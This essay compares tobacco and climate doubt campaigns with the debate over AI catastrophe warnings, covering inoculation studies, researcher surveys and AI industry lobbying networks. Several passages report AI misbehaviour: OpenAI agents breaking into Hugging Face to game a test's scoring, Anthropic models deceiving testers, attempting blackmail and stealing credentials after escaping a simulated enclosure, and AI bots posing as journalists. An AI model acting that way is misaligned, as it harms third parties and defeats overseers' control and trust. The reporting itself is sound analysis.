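The best-known experiment, reported in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, comes from Sander van der Linden and three colleagues. In 2017 they described how about 2,200 Americans estimated, from 0 to 100 percent, how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, both before and after seeing various messages. One message was a pie chart showing that 97 percent agree. Another was a screenshot of the website for the Oregon petition, whose claim about 31,000 dissenting scientists had been the most convincing of several falsehoods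 in an earlier survey. Some participants saw the pie chart, then a warning, then the petition. This is inoculation, which means warning people about a misleading argument and showing its flaw before they meet it. The average estimates changed as follows:

| What participants saw | Change in estimate, in points |
|---|---|
| Pie chart only | +19.7 |
| Petition only | −9.0 |
| Pie chart, then petition | +0.5 |
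| Pie chart, general warning, then petition | +6.5 |
| Pie chart, detailed warning, then petition | +12.7 |

People who saw both messages raised their estimates by half a point, rather than the 10.7 points (19.7 − 9.0) expected if the two effects had simply added up. The petition therefore lowered estimates by about 19 points when it followed the pie chart, more than twice its effect alone. Perhaps people who see two contradictory claims discard both and return to their first guess. If so, advocates of doubt have the easier job, because they only need to cancel the other message to keep public opinion where it started.

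The general warning said that some politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to make scientists seem divided. It preserved a third of the pie chart's effect (6.5 ÷ 19.7). The detailed warning added that some of the petition's signatures were fake and that fewer than 1 percent of the signers had a background in climate science. It preserved almost two-thirds of the effect (12.7 ÷ 19.7).

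These effects are large, but participants were reporting what they thought scientists believed a few minutes after reading a number, and such answers are easy to shift. The result also concerns the level of belief more than the partisan gap. The inoculations worked about equally well for Republicans, independents and Democrats, and a petition that lowered everyone's estimate by nine points would not widen the gap between the parties.

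Two other experiments found the unequal effect needed to widen the gap. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker, also writing in 2017, gave about 700 Americans a news article that presented a contrarian and a mainstream scientist as equals. It lowered estimates of the scientific consensus overall, but most among strong supporters of free markets. Their second study, with about 400 people, used the Oregon petition and found polarization in the strict sense, as free-market supporters became less likely to accept human-caused warming and people with little faith in free markets became more likely to accept it. However, the second study had only about a hundred people in each condition, which is few for detecting whether an effect differs by worldview. Support for free markets is also not the same as being a Republican.

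In 2016, Aaron McCright and three colleagues tested a denial counter-frame, a message that opposes calls for climate action by denying the science. About 1,600 Americans read texts that urged action on climate change as an economic opportunity, a matter of national security, a Christian duty or a benefit to public health. Some of the texts also contained the denial message. The four arguments for action had little or no effect. The denial message reduced belief in human-caused warming, trust in climate science and support for cutting emissions, and it affected conservatives more than moderates or liberals.

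Both teams therefore found that doubt can widen the partisan gap between people who see the same words. In daily life, conservatives are more likely to choose media that carry contrarian claims, so forced exposure in a laboratory could understate the effect on the gap. It could also overstate the effect, because people pay more attention to a paragraph they must read for a survey than to an advertisement.

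### How long the effect lasts

Most of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes, but a decades-long campaign depends on effects that last or can be renewed. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood addressed this in 2022 by surveying a panel four times, with 2,898 people remaining in the final survey. They randomly assigned participants to read news about climate science, skeptical opinion articles, political coverage of the issue, or something unrelated.

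News about climate science immediately made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Republicans and people who had rejected human-caused warming, but the improvement had faded by later surveys. Skeptical opinion articles reduced the gains from science coverage, while coverage of the conflict between the parties did not.

The last result counts against the simplest version of the party-cue theory, which predicts that news of Democrats and Republicans fighting over climate would push Republicans away from the science. It doesn't refute Merkley and Stecula, because their experiment used a more direct cue and participants in this study had already lived through many years of party conflict. If the effect of accurate reporting fades within weeks, that of misleading articles may too, and a sponsor who wants to keep influencing readers would have to keep paying for new ones. Think tanks with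 steady donors were well placed to keep publishing them.

Inoculation would be one way to test how much such messages matter outside the laboratory, since a population protected against doubt should polarize less. The evidence that it protects people is now mixed. Cook and his colleagues succeeded with a warning that never mentioned climate change. They showed people an old cigarette advertisement that cited thousands of physicians, explained the trick of using fake experts, and found that the Oregon petition no longer polarized them.

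Tobia Spampatti and three colleagues then tested six strategies for protecting people against climate misinformation, on 6,816 people in 12 countries. Each strategy stressed one of six things: the scientific consensus, the trustworthiness of scientists, open discussion of the arguments for and against climate action, the morality of emissions, the importance of accuracy, or positive emotions. Participants then read a series of real misleading messages about climate science and policy. The messages lowered belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations and warmth toward climate action by 0.33, and the strategies gave almost no protection against them.

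The contrast with van der Linden's results is smaller than it looks. His most effective warning rebutted the one claim that participants were about to see, while Spampatti's participants saw many claims after a general message. Several of the six strategies also aren't inoculation in the usual sense. Encouraging positive emotions, for example, doesn't show people the flaw in an argument. The 12-country study is still the more realistic test of a public information campaign, because nobody can rebut every misleading claim just before it appears.

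### How much of the gap this can explain

The experiments allow a rough estimate of direct persuasion. If beliefs follow a bell curve and everyone above a certain point says yes to a pollster, a downward shift of 0.16 standard deviations, the effect on belief in Spampatti's study, would lower the share saying yes from 50 percent to about 44. A campaign with that effect on Republicans and none on Democrats would widen the gap by about six points. The fall among Republicans in the Gallup polls, from 49 to 29 percent, corresponds to a shift of about 0.53 standard deviations, more than three times as large. Repeated exposure could add up to that, but only if the effects lasted, and Nyhan's panel suggests that they fade.

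Direct persuasion by contrarian messages therefore probably explains several points of the partisan gap, but not most of it. This estimate could be too low for regular listeners to conservative talk radio, who heard such messages every day for years, and it is too high for the many Republicans who rarely encountered them.

The news studies and Tesler's experiment point to politicians as the larger cause, and the international surveys also indicate that the American gap comes from American politics rather than from conservatism itself. This evidence can't show how much of the politicians' influence came from what the campaigns persuaded them to say and how much from what they would have said anyway. The campaigns could be responsible for more than half of the gap if they were decisive in turning the Republican Party against climate policy, or for as little as the few points from direct persuasion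 if the party would have turned regardless.

The lower end of that range is hard to believe, because the documents show that the campaigns spent years cultivating Republican politicians and supplied many of the arguments those politicians later used. The upper end is just as hard to defend, because many other issues split the parties in the same years without a comparable campaign. The campaigns very likely widened the gap, and more through Republican leaders than through Republican voters, but any precise figure for their share would be a guess.

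## Could the same strategy be used against AI warnings? The argument since 2018

Any industry could copy the climate campaigns if it had a profitable product, faced a warning that could lead to regulation, and had a few credentialed doubters. In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, asked whether the same strategy could be used against warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Superintelligence is the usual subject of warnings about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

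Baum distinguished intellectual skeptics, who want to understand the subject better, from politicized skeptics, who voice doubt in public to achieve something else, such as stopping a regulation. One person can be both, and Baum admitted that the line is not always clear. The second category is also broader than manufactured doubt. It includes a professor who plays down superintelligence to protect his field's funding, even if no company pays him and he believes what he says.

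Baum had such professors in mind. The field's early researchers made grand predictions that did not come true, and in 1973 a critical report led Britain's Science Research Council to sharply cut its support for AI. Researchers who remembered those years had reason to disown talk of superintelligent machines. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, a summary of the paper, some of them appeared to do so to protect the field's reputation and funding, while AI companies showed only hints of politicized skepticism. Nobody was running advertising campaigns, though one critic had quoted a comparison of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned about superintelligence, to Donald Trump, and later apologized.

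### What would help or hinder a campaign

Baum thought a deliberate campaign would have several advantages. Many of the people best qualified to judge the risk build AI for a living, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had also studied whether it caused cancer. Academics with their own reasons for doubt could be persuasive spokesmen without taking any company's money. The uncertainty would also last, because nobody can safely test a machine whose mere existence might be catastrophic. And unlike cigarette makers, companies like Google and Facebook run the channels through which much of the public gets its information.

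Other conditions made a campaign less likely. In 2018 it was unclear how profitable advanced AI would be, and companies rarely fund doubt campaigns unless they have profits to protect. Of 45 projects then working on artificial general intelligence, AI that can reason across many subjects, only two dismissed the risks. The founders of Facebook and of Google's parent company controlled most of the votes in their companies, so they could resist shareholders who wanted a campaign, though leaders at both had already voiced doubts about superintelligence. Baum also foresaw that companies might instead express concern in order to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

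He proposed five responses. Honest skeptics could turn down speaking invitations from people who would use their remarks as a political tool. Researchers could work toward a consensus and publicize it. Before AI companies settled on a policy, outsiders could urge them to avoid politicized skepticism. Anyone rebutting a false claim should lead with the correct information and warn readers before repeating the error. And the field should insist that nobody abuse the burden of proof for private gain.

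The advice on consensus and rebuttal is harder to follow for AI than for climate. In van der Linden's experiment, much of the effect came from a pie chart showing scientific agreement, and Baum doubted that AI researchers would ever agree the way climate scientists do. He also left open whether the skeptics were right.

### Calls for more evidence

People who doubt AI warnings often ask for better evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares such requests with the "deny and delay playbook" of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. It prints three quotations without names and asks readers to guess the subject of each. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".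 In a 2024 letter opposing a California AI bill, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress said that current evidence did not justify the bill's precautions.

The three passages sound alike, but people who sincerely find the evidence lacking use the same words as people who are stalling. Lofgren's letter also said there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced AI models, which in 2024 was a fair description of what had happened so far. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp.

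More usefully, they distinguish rules that restrict a product from rules that make companies document and disclose what they know, so that regulators can find out whether a danger exists. It is reasonable to ask for strong evidence before adopting the first kind. But opposing the second kind for lack of evidence helps keep regulators from getting that evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules of the second kind.

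They also found that five of the 17 academics who signed a 2024 article calling for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded technology companies. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. The article should have told readers about these ties. Undisclosed ties are one outward sign of manufactured doubt, but they fall well short of proving a campaign. The other 12 academics had no such ties, and the article also called for incident reporting and a registry, which a company trying to keep information from regulators would probably not want.

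### Who holds the data

Companies can also influence what evidence exists. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a technology company can do this without faking anything. It can publish only the findings that suit it. It can also fund outside researchers who already favor its position, or studies that blame users for a product's harms.

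A company can also choose the standard of proof. Meta's researchers used a significance level of 0.1 when they measured Facebook's benefits to well-being, accepting a 10 percent risk of mistaking chance for a real effect. A study of the 2020 election that Meta took part in used a stricter standard. It estimated that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Trump by 2.6 percent, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the many outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers reported the effect as not significant. It would have been significant at the 0.1 level used in the well-being research. The correction was good practice, so this example shows only how much can depend on such choices.

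Most of these cases involve social media, but the problem could be worse for AI. In the 1980s a university scientist could check Exxon's claims with public data from Mauna Loa and the world's weather stations, but outsiders can't examine an unreleased AI model unless its owner lets them. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article from SMARTmania, reports that OpenAI chose to invite two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate an attack its AI agents carried out in July 2026.

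### Climate in 1989 and AI in 2026

The profit motive that Baum was unsure about now exists. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, are both considering stock market listings that could value each at a trillion dollars. The oil companies in 1989 were defending sales they already had, whereas much of an AI company's value depends on products it has yet to build. A rule against training more powerful models would therefore threaten the growth investors are paying for, even though it would leave today's products on sale.

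The evidence that AI is dangerous is weaker than the evidence for warming was in 1989. By then scientists had long understood how carbon dioxide warms the planet and could estimate by how much. No formula connects an AI system's abilities to the chance that it will escape control, so researchers rely on experiments and accidents. In the July attack, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined in breaking into the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored and beat it. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes controlled experiments at Anthropic in which models deceived their testers, attempted blackmail in a simulation, or stole credentials after breaking out of a simulated enclosure. These cases show that current systems sometimes pursue a goal by means their makers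 never authorized, but not that a future system could defeat every human attempt to stop it.

In one respect the AI evidence is easier for the public to grasp. Nobody in 1989 could prove that emissions had caused a particular storm, whereas the attack on Hugging Face hit a specific company on a known date. But neither the presence nor the absence of small accidents reliably predicts large ones. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

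Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has said that climate change left decades to respond and AI may not, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If he is right, a campaign of doubt would need to delay regulation for only a few years, not the decades that tobacco and oil companies needed. Short-term forecasts also make it easier to hold forecasters to account. Anyone who predicts disaster by 2030 will have to explain fairly soon if it doesn't happen, though they can always postpone the date.

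### What AI researchers think

In 1989 climate scientists agreed on the mechanism of warming but not on its size or timing. AI researchers disagree on more basic matters. The fullest recent evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them since 2016. It invited researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023, collected answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

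Two other surveys asked different questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 to describe their main worry in their own words. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds.

| Respondents | Question | Result |
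|---|---|---|
| 1,489 of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, December 2024 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18%; 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25% |
| 3,718 researchers who answered the open question, mid-2024 | The one thing about AI that worries you most | Existential risk 3%, alignment and control 4%, malicious use 11% |
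| 272 experts in the Delphi study, late 2025 | Chance of a catastrophe by 2030, for each of 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |

The first two results are compatible. A researcher can think AI has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The probabilities in the third result can't be used as estimates of the chance of extinction, because in that study a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe.

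O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts survey itself. They write that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The survey contains evidence for the first objection. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but the date they gave for a 50 percent chance that machines could take over every occupation was 2098. People with firm views would not give such different answers to such similar questions.

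The low response rate is another problem, because worried researchers may have been more or less willing to answer than others. O'Donovan and colleagues had an even lower rate, 7.6 percent. AI Impacts at least reported how many people it invited, which the organizers of the Oregon petition never did.

The survey suggests that a large share of published AI researchers do not regard the risk as negligible, but it does not show agreement on what to do. Thirty-four percent of respondents wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years, and the same share wanted it slower, though 72 percent wanted more safety research. All of these answers predate the accidents of 2026. In October 2026, a Cybernews poll of only 103 researchers found that 64 percent thought it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii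 avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

### Companies that issue the warnings

The largest difference from climate is that heads of AI companies have themselves warned of the danger. No major oil company in 1989 was telling the public that its product might end civilization. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a worldwide halt, quotes three heads of AI companies saying something close to that. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. Sam Altman of OpenAI called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk of xAI called AI a fundamental risk to civilization. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development, and Altman agreed.

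Others in the industry disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the field's highest award with Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should keep existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computers. If a campaign like the one against climate science comes, it will therefore probably come from part of the industry. Its backers will have to explain why rival companies are warning the public about their own products.

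The public warnings also change what internal documents could reveal. In the tobacco and oil cases, the damaging papers showed that companies knew more than they admitted. A memo in which Amodei called AI dangerous would reveal little, because he has said so publicly. There could still be a smaller gap between what AI companies say and what they believe. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press and express more fear in private. This is so far one former employee's account, but if it is true, even the companies that warn are understating what they believe.

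### The charge that the warnings are the campaign

Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, added that he put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years, though he called the risk from today's models low. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that their posts made headlines far outside the industry. Critics replied that the alarm served somebody's interests.

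One version of the charge is that warnings about AI's dangers help sell it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking huge investments need people to believe their technology is very powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. He writes that a system that could wipe out civilization could surely handle some work emails. Serazio, a professor of communication, doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He thinks the danger may be real and that the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

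The magazine Prospect argues instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as spreading false information, using creative work without permission and displacing workers. Jack Stilgoe, a co-author of O'Donovan's survey, says there that governments lose sight of who holds power now if they regulate for "a future fantasy". The linguist Emily Bender objects that journalists treat people inside the industry as the natural experts and put critics in a "sceptics box". On this view, AI companies gain even from frightening coverage because they still define the problem.

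The charge of regulatory capture is the one most familiar from other industries. If the public comes to believe advanced AI is too dangerous for most people to handle, governments may license a few large companies and shut out everyone else. Compliance also takes up a larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's.

Some critics instead see an organized campaign behind the alarm, with a few rich donors paying for much of the advocacy. Welborn (2026), in *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, reposted an editorial claiming that the sudden panic of September "can't be organic" because nothing in public relations happens by accident. But the editorial itself lists earlier warnings from the novel *Dune* in 1965, Stephen Hawking in 2014 and the heads of AI companies in 2023, so the fear was not sudden. The panic also came only two months after OpenAI's agents attacked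 Hugging Face.

There is organized advocacy, though. After Coxon resigned, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of whom discussed human extinction. Musk promised $10 million for AI safety research after an early conference on the subject, and he now owns an AI company. The four tests for manufactured doubt can be reversed to judge such efforts. A sponsor of false alarm would have to gain from the fear and have reason to think the danger is smaller than it claims. Musk may meet the money test, but no one has produced evidence that he or other donors privately think the risk is small. A philanthropist who believes the warnings does not meet the knowledge test, just as a libertarian foundation that sincerely disbelieved climate science did not. Palisade also put its name on the interviews and said that safety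 researchers were overrepresented in them.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Scott Alexander answered these charges on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He gave three arguments and called the theories that the warnings serve a corporate plot "clearly false".

His first argument is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried as those who have one. He cites the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents he describes as mostly academics without company ties, and names Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic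 researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

The evidence shows that many independent researchers are worried, but not that they are as worried as company employees. Testing that would require comparing the two groups, and AI Impacts says its sample probably has too few people from the leading companies. Resignations are also a biased sample, because engineers who leave for reasons unrelated to AI risk don't make the news. Still, marketing doesn't easily explain why people would give up shares to criticize the company that issued them.

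Alexander's second argument is that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. Amodei debated the risk of superintelligence with other worried researchers in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had an AI business. Altman published his remark about the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI. This is strong evidence that they didn't invent the fear for commercial reasons. The evidence is weakest for Altman, who may already have been considering a company when he made his remark.

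One passage Alexander quotes in Altman's defense also gives some support to the regulatory capture theory. In 2015 Altman wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Someone who sees himself as one of the good guys can sincerely fear AI and still want rules that favor his own company.

The third argument is that plots like these would be "incredibly dumb". The cigarette makers' public relations firm gave them similar advice, warning them against even hinting at a danger. The comparison is imperfect because the abilities that might make an AI system dangerous also make it valuable, whereas causing cancer never made a cigarette more attractive. But it is still risky to advertise a product by telling legislators, who can ban it, that it might kill everyone.

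Alexander's reply works well against anyone who says the warnings are a lie. It is much weaker against Serazio or Prospect, who accept that the fear may be sincere and object to its effects. A company could also find people who are sincerely alarmed about AI and whose message is useful to it, and give them a larger audience, as the 1998 communications plan proposed to do with sincere climate doubters.

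The critics offer little evidence that the warnings have those effects. Serazio gives no figures showing that frightened customers buy more, and he calls AI deeply unpopular. Prospect has not shown that attention to extinction reduces attention to other harms. Researchers evidently worry about both. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about false information, compared with 46 percent about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

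Geoffrey Irving, one of the people Palisade interviewed, makes a harder criticism. Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about one in two, says the companies exaggerate how much of their problem is coordination and could simply stop on their own. A company that asks for a slowdown every rival must join gives up very little until the rivals agree. Its position can be honest, but it also lets the company warn about the race while continuing to compete.

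### Why honest doubt is easier to defend for AI

Someone who doubted human-caused warming in 1989 was asking for more proof that a known physical effect had become visible, and temperature measurements provided most of it over the next decade. Someone who doubts today that AI will cause a catastrophe isn't rejecting an established effect. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that there is no past data against which to calibrate such forecasts. Nobody can check an estimated 10 percent chance of extinction against decades of measurements, as researchers can with Exxon's projections.

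The doubters also have specific objections. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says that a scientific claim must be open to disproof and that these predictions give too little detail for that. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI system could make a virus capable of killing everyone. He says the ingredients must be combined in the right order and at the right temperature, and that if this were easy, designing drugs would be too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a clever enough system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, but this doesn't address the difficulty of the biology.

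Disagreement among experts also leaves room for such doubt. Nearly half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey put the risk below 10 percent. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the danger before 2050, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80 percent, others thought it low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number. Hinton considers 10 percent within a decade a reasonable estimate, but he also says that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

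Manufactured doubt is easier to produce about AI than about climate change, because a sponsor could easily find sincere experts to promote. It is also harder to prove, because an internal memo predicting catastrophe would record an opinion rather than a finding. Comparing what a company knew with what it told the public would work better on narrower questions, such as whether its model had evaded its controls in a test.

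Doubt about the size of the risk also doesn't settle what governments should do about it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent may reasonably oppose a ban on training larger models but still has good reason to support rules that make companies report accidents and open their systems to outside testers. They would produce the evidence that Khlaaf and other skeptics say is missing.

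## AI industry influence campaigns in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 New York and California were considering laws that would make AI companies disclose safety information, and part of the industry organized to stop states from writing such rules. That August, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new $100 million political network called Leading the Future. The network centers on a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, names three other early backers: the AI search company Perplexity, the investor Ron Conway, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

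The network's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, said they would counter "a vast force" that was trying to slow down AI and create a patchwork of regulation. They wanted one national approach in place of differing state laws. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had already supported a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate removed from a budget bill that summer. The reporter Quiroz-Gutierrez also expected the network to counter Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's case for regulation, though the network's own announcement was about innovation, jobs and competition with China.

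Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to defeat critics and reward supporters in both parties. Vlasto was also a spokesman for Fairshake. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes the method of running advertisements about subjects voters already care about, such as the economy and immigration, without necessarily mentioning AI.

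The network also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which filed to incorporate in Nevada in July 2025. As a 501(c)(4), it can keep its donors secret.

OpenAI denies that either group speaks for it. The newsletter Obsolete, which is sharply critical of the company, has collected the evidence on both sides. Brockman and his wife gave millions of dollars. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, helped set up the super PAC but says he has had no part in running it since. In June 2026 OpenAI said that the Brockmans had given in a personal capacity and that the company did not direct Leading the Future or have any view into its operations. That month Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, and OpenAI again denied it. Leamer may have meant Brockman. The evidence shows that OpenAI's leaders helped create and fund the network,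 but it does not show that the company itself did so.

### The subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers used the case to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticized the company. One was Encode, an advocacy group that supported California's AI safety bill. Another was The Midas Project, a small AI safety nonprofit that campaigns against OpenAI and later broke several of the stories about Leading the Future.

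Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made his subpoena from OpenAI public in October 2025. He said a sheriff's deputy had delivered it to his home and that it demanded his private messages about the California bill. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in court and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode and The Midas Project both said that Musk was not funding them.

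OpenAI sent the subpoenas, but its reasons are disputed. Kwon's explanation would justify a request for funding records, but not one for messages about a state bill, which had little to do with Musk's case. Lawyers routinely ask for more than they need, so the breadth of the demand does not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Still, answering such a demand is expensive for a group with a handful of employees, whatever its purpose. Joshua Achiam, who then worked at OpenAI, said publicly that the subpoenas did not look good.

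### The paid "grassroots" list

By March 2026 Build American AI said it had the support of more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used data from Google and Meta to show that the group had found them by spending between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements that asked people for their contact details, or roughly $1.00 to $1.20 per name. The advertisements had 10 to 12 million views. Leading the Future's leaders later told another publication that the list had grown to nearly a million.

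Some of the advertisements included the line "Congress must act now" or a request to support a national standard, which could sound like a call for stricter rules. But Build American AI wrote a letter for supporters to send, asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Someone who signed up because they were worried about AI may therefore have joined a campaign against the laws they wanted. Neither organization addressed the questions Transformer sent.

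The spending is well documented in the advertising platforms' own records. Calling the group astroturf is only partly fair. Most of the people on its mailing list seem to be real, and many advocacy groups recruit through advertising. But the group paid about a dollar for each name, and the word "grassroots" suggests that people organized themselves.

Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had already used such a list. Few of its members became active organizers, but the list allowed the industry to talk about "crypto voters" instead of a few rich donors.

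### A news site without reporters

In April 2026 someone named Michael Chen, who said he reported for a news site called The Wire by Acutus, emailed Calvin to ask for an interview. The questions were loaded, the article already had a title, and Chen offered only a written interview. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project and writes for its publication, Model Republic.

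Johnston found in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that the site had published 94 articles since late December 2025 without naming an author or editor. A detection program classified 69 percent of them as entirely AI-generated and another 28 percent as partly so. Such programs make mistakes, but the site's own code supported the result. Any visitor's browser could download parts of the editing system, which included a button to generate a draft and a field of suggested questions for an "AI interviewer". The records also showed that a human typically took 44 seconds to work through the issues raised by the automated review, and that the site published 42 articles that its own software had marked as needing revision. Chen was almost certainly a program. At least one real person, a Harvard professor, gave the site quotes believing he was helping independent journalists.

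About 15 percent of the site's articles dealt with AI. They criticized Anthropic and state regulation, and blamed journalists and activists for violence against OpenAI. One concerned John Sherman, a podcaster who warns about AI risk and had said that people would burn down data centers if they understood the danger. The site reported that it had contacted clients of Sherman's video business, which was unrelated to the podcast, to ask whether they would keep working with him. Many other articles favored drug companies, cryptocurrency firms or Republican Senate candidates.

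The evidence about who was behind the site was weaker. Patrick Hynes, head of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, was one of the few people to share its articles, and the site's subjects matched the interests of several Novus clients. Novus also listed as a client Targeted Victory, whose chief executive is Zac Moffatt of the super PAC Leading the Future. Johnston inferred that the super PAC might be paying for the site, but qualified the inference with "If I'm right." The links to OpenAI were circumstantial, as Landymore noted in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*.

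Leading the Future then confirmed part of the inference, that somebody working for the network had used the site. It said it had not known about the platform and did not use it, but that a third-party vendor apparently had, "without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's contract. Whether anyone at Leading the Future ordered or saw the articles is still unknown. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) points out that when donors, super PACs, consultants and public relations firms each hire the next, those at the top can deny knowledge, sometimes truthfully.

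Johnston is not a neutral reporter, since OpenAI had subpoenaed his organization and he says an anonymous account connected with the same political operation had attacked him personally. But readers could check the code themselves, and Leading the Future did not dispute the main finding. The site had almost no readers even before the story broke, and it had published nothing new by August.

### Influencers and the Chinese threat

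About a week later, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that Build American AI was paying social media influencers. She knew because a marketing agency had offered her the work. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the campaign had two phases. In the first, influencers praised American AI in posts about family life or personal productivity. In the second, agencies looked for people to warn that China's progress threatened American jobs, privacy and security. Some creators turned the offer down because they disliked putting politics into lifestyle videos.

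The agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* reproduces a sample script in Russian, in which the speaker says she has just learned how hard China is trying to overtake the United States. If China succeeds, she says, it could get her children's personal data and take jobs that belong in America. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, says the agencies were looking for "left-of-center" influencers.

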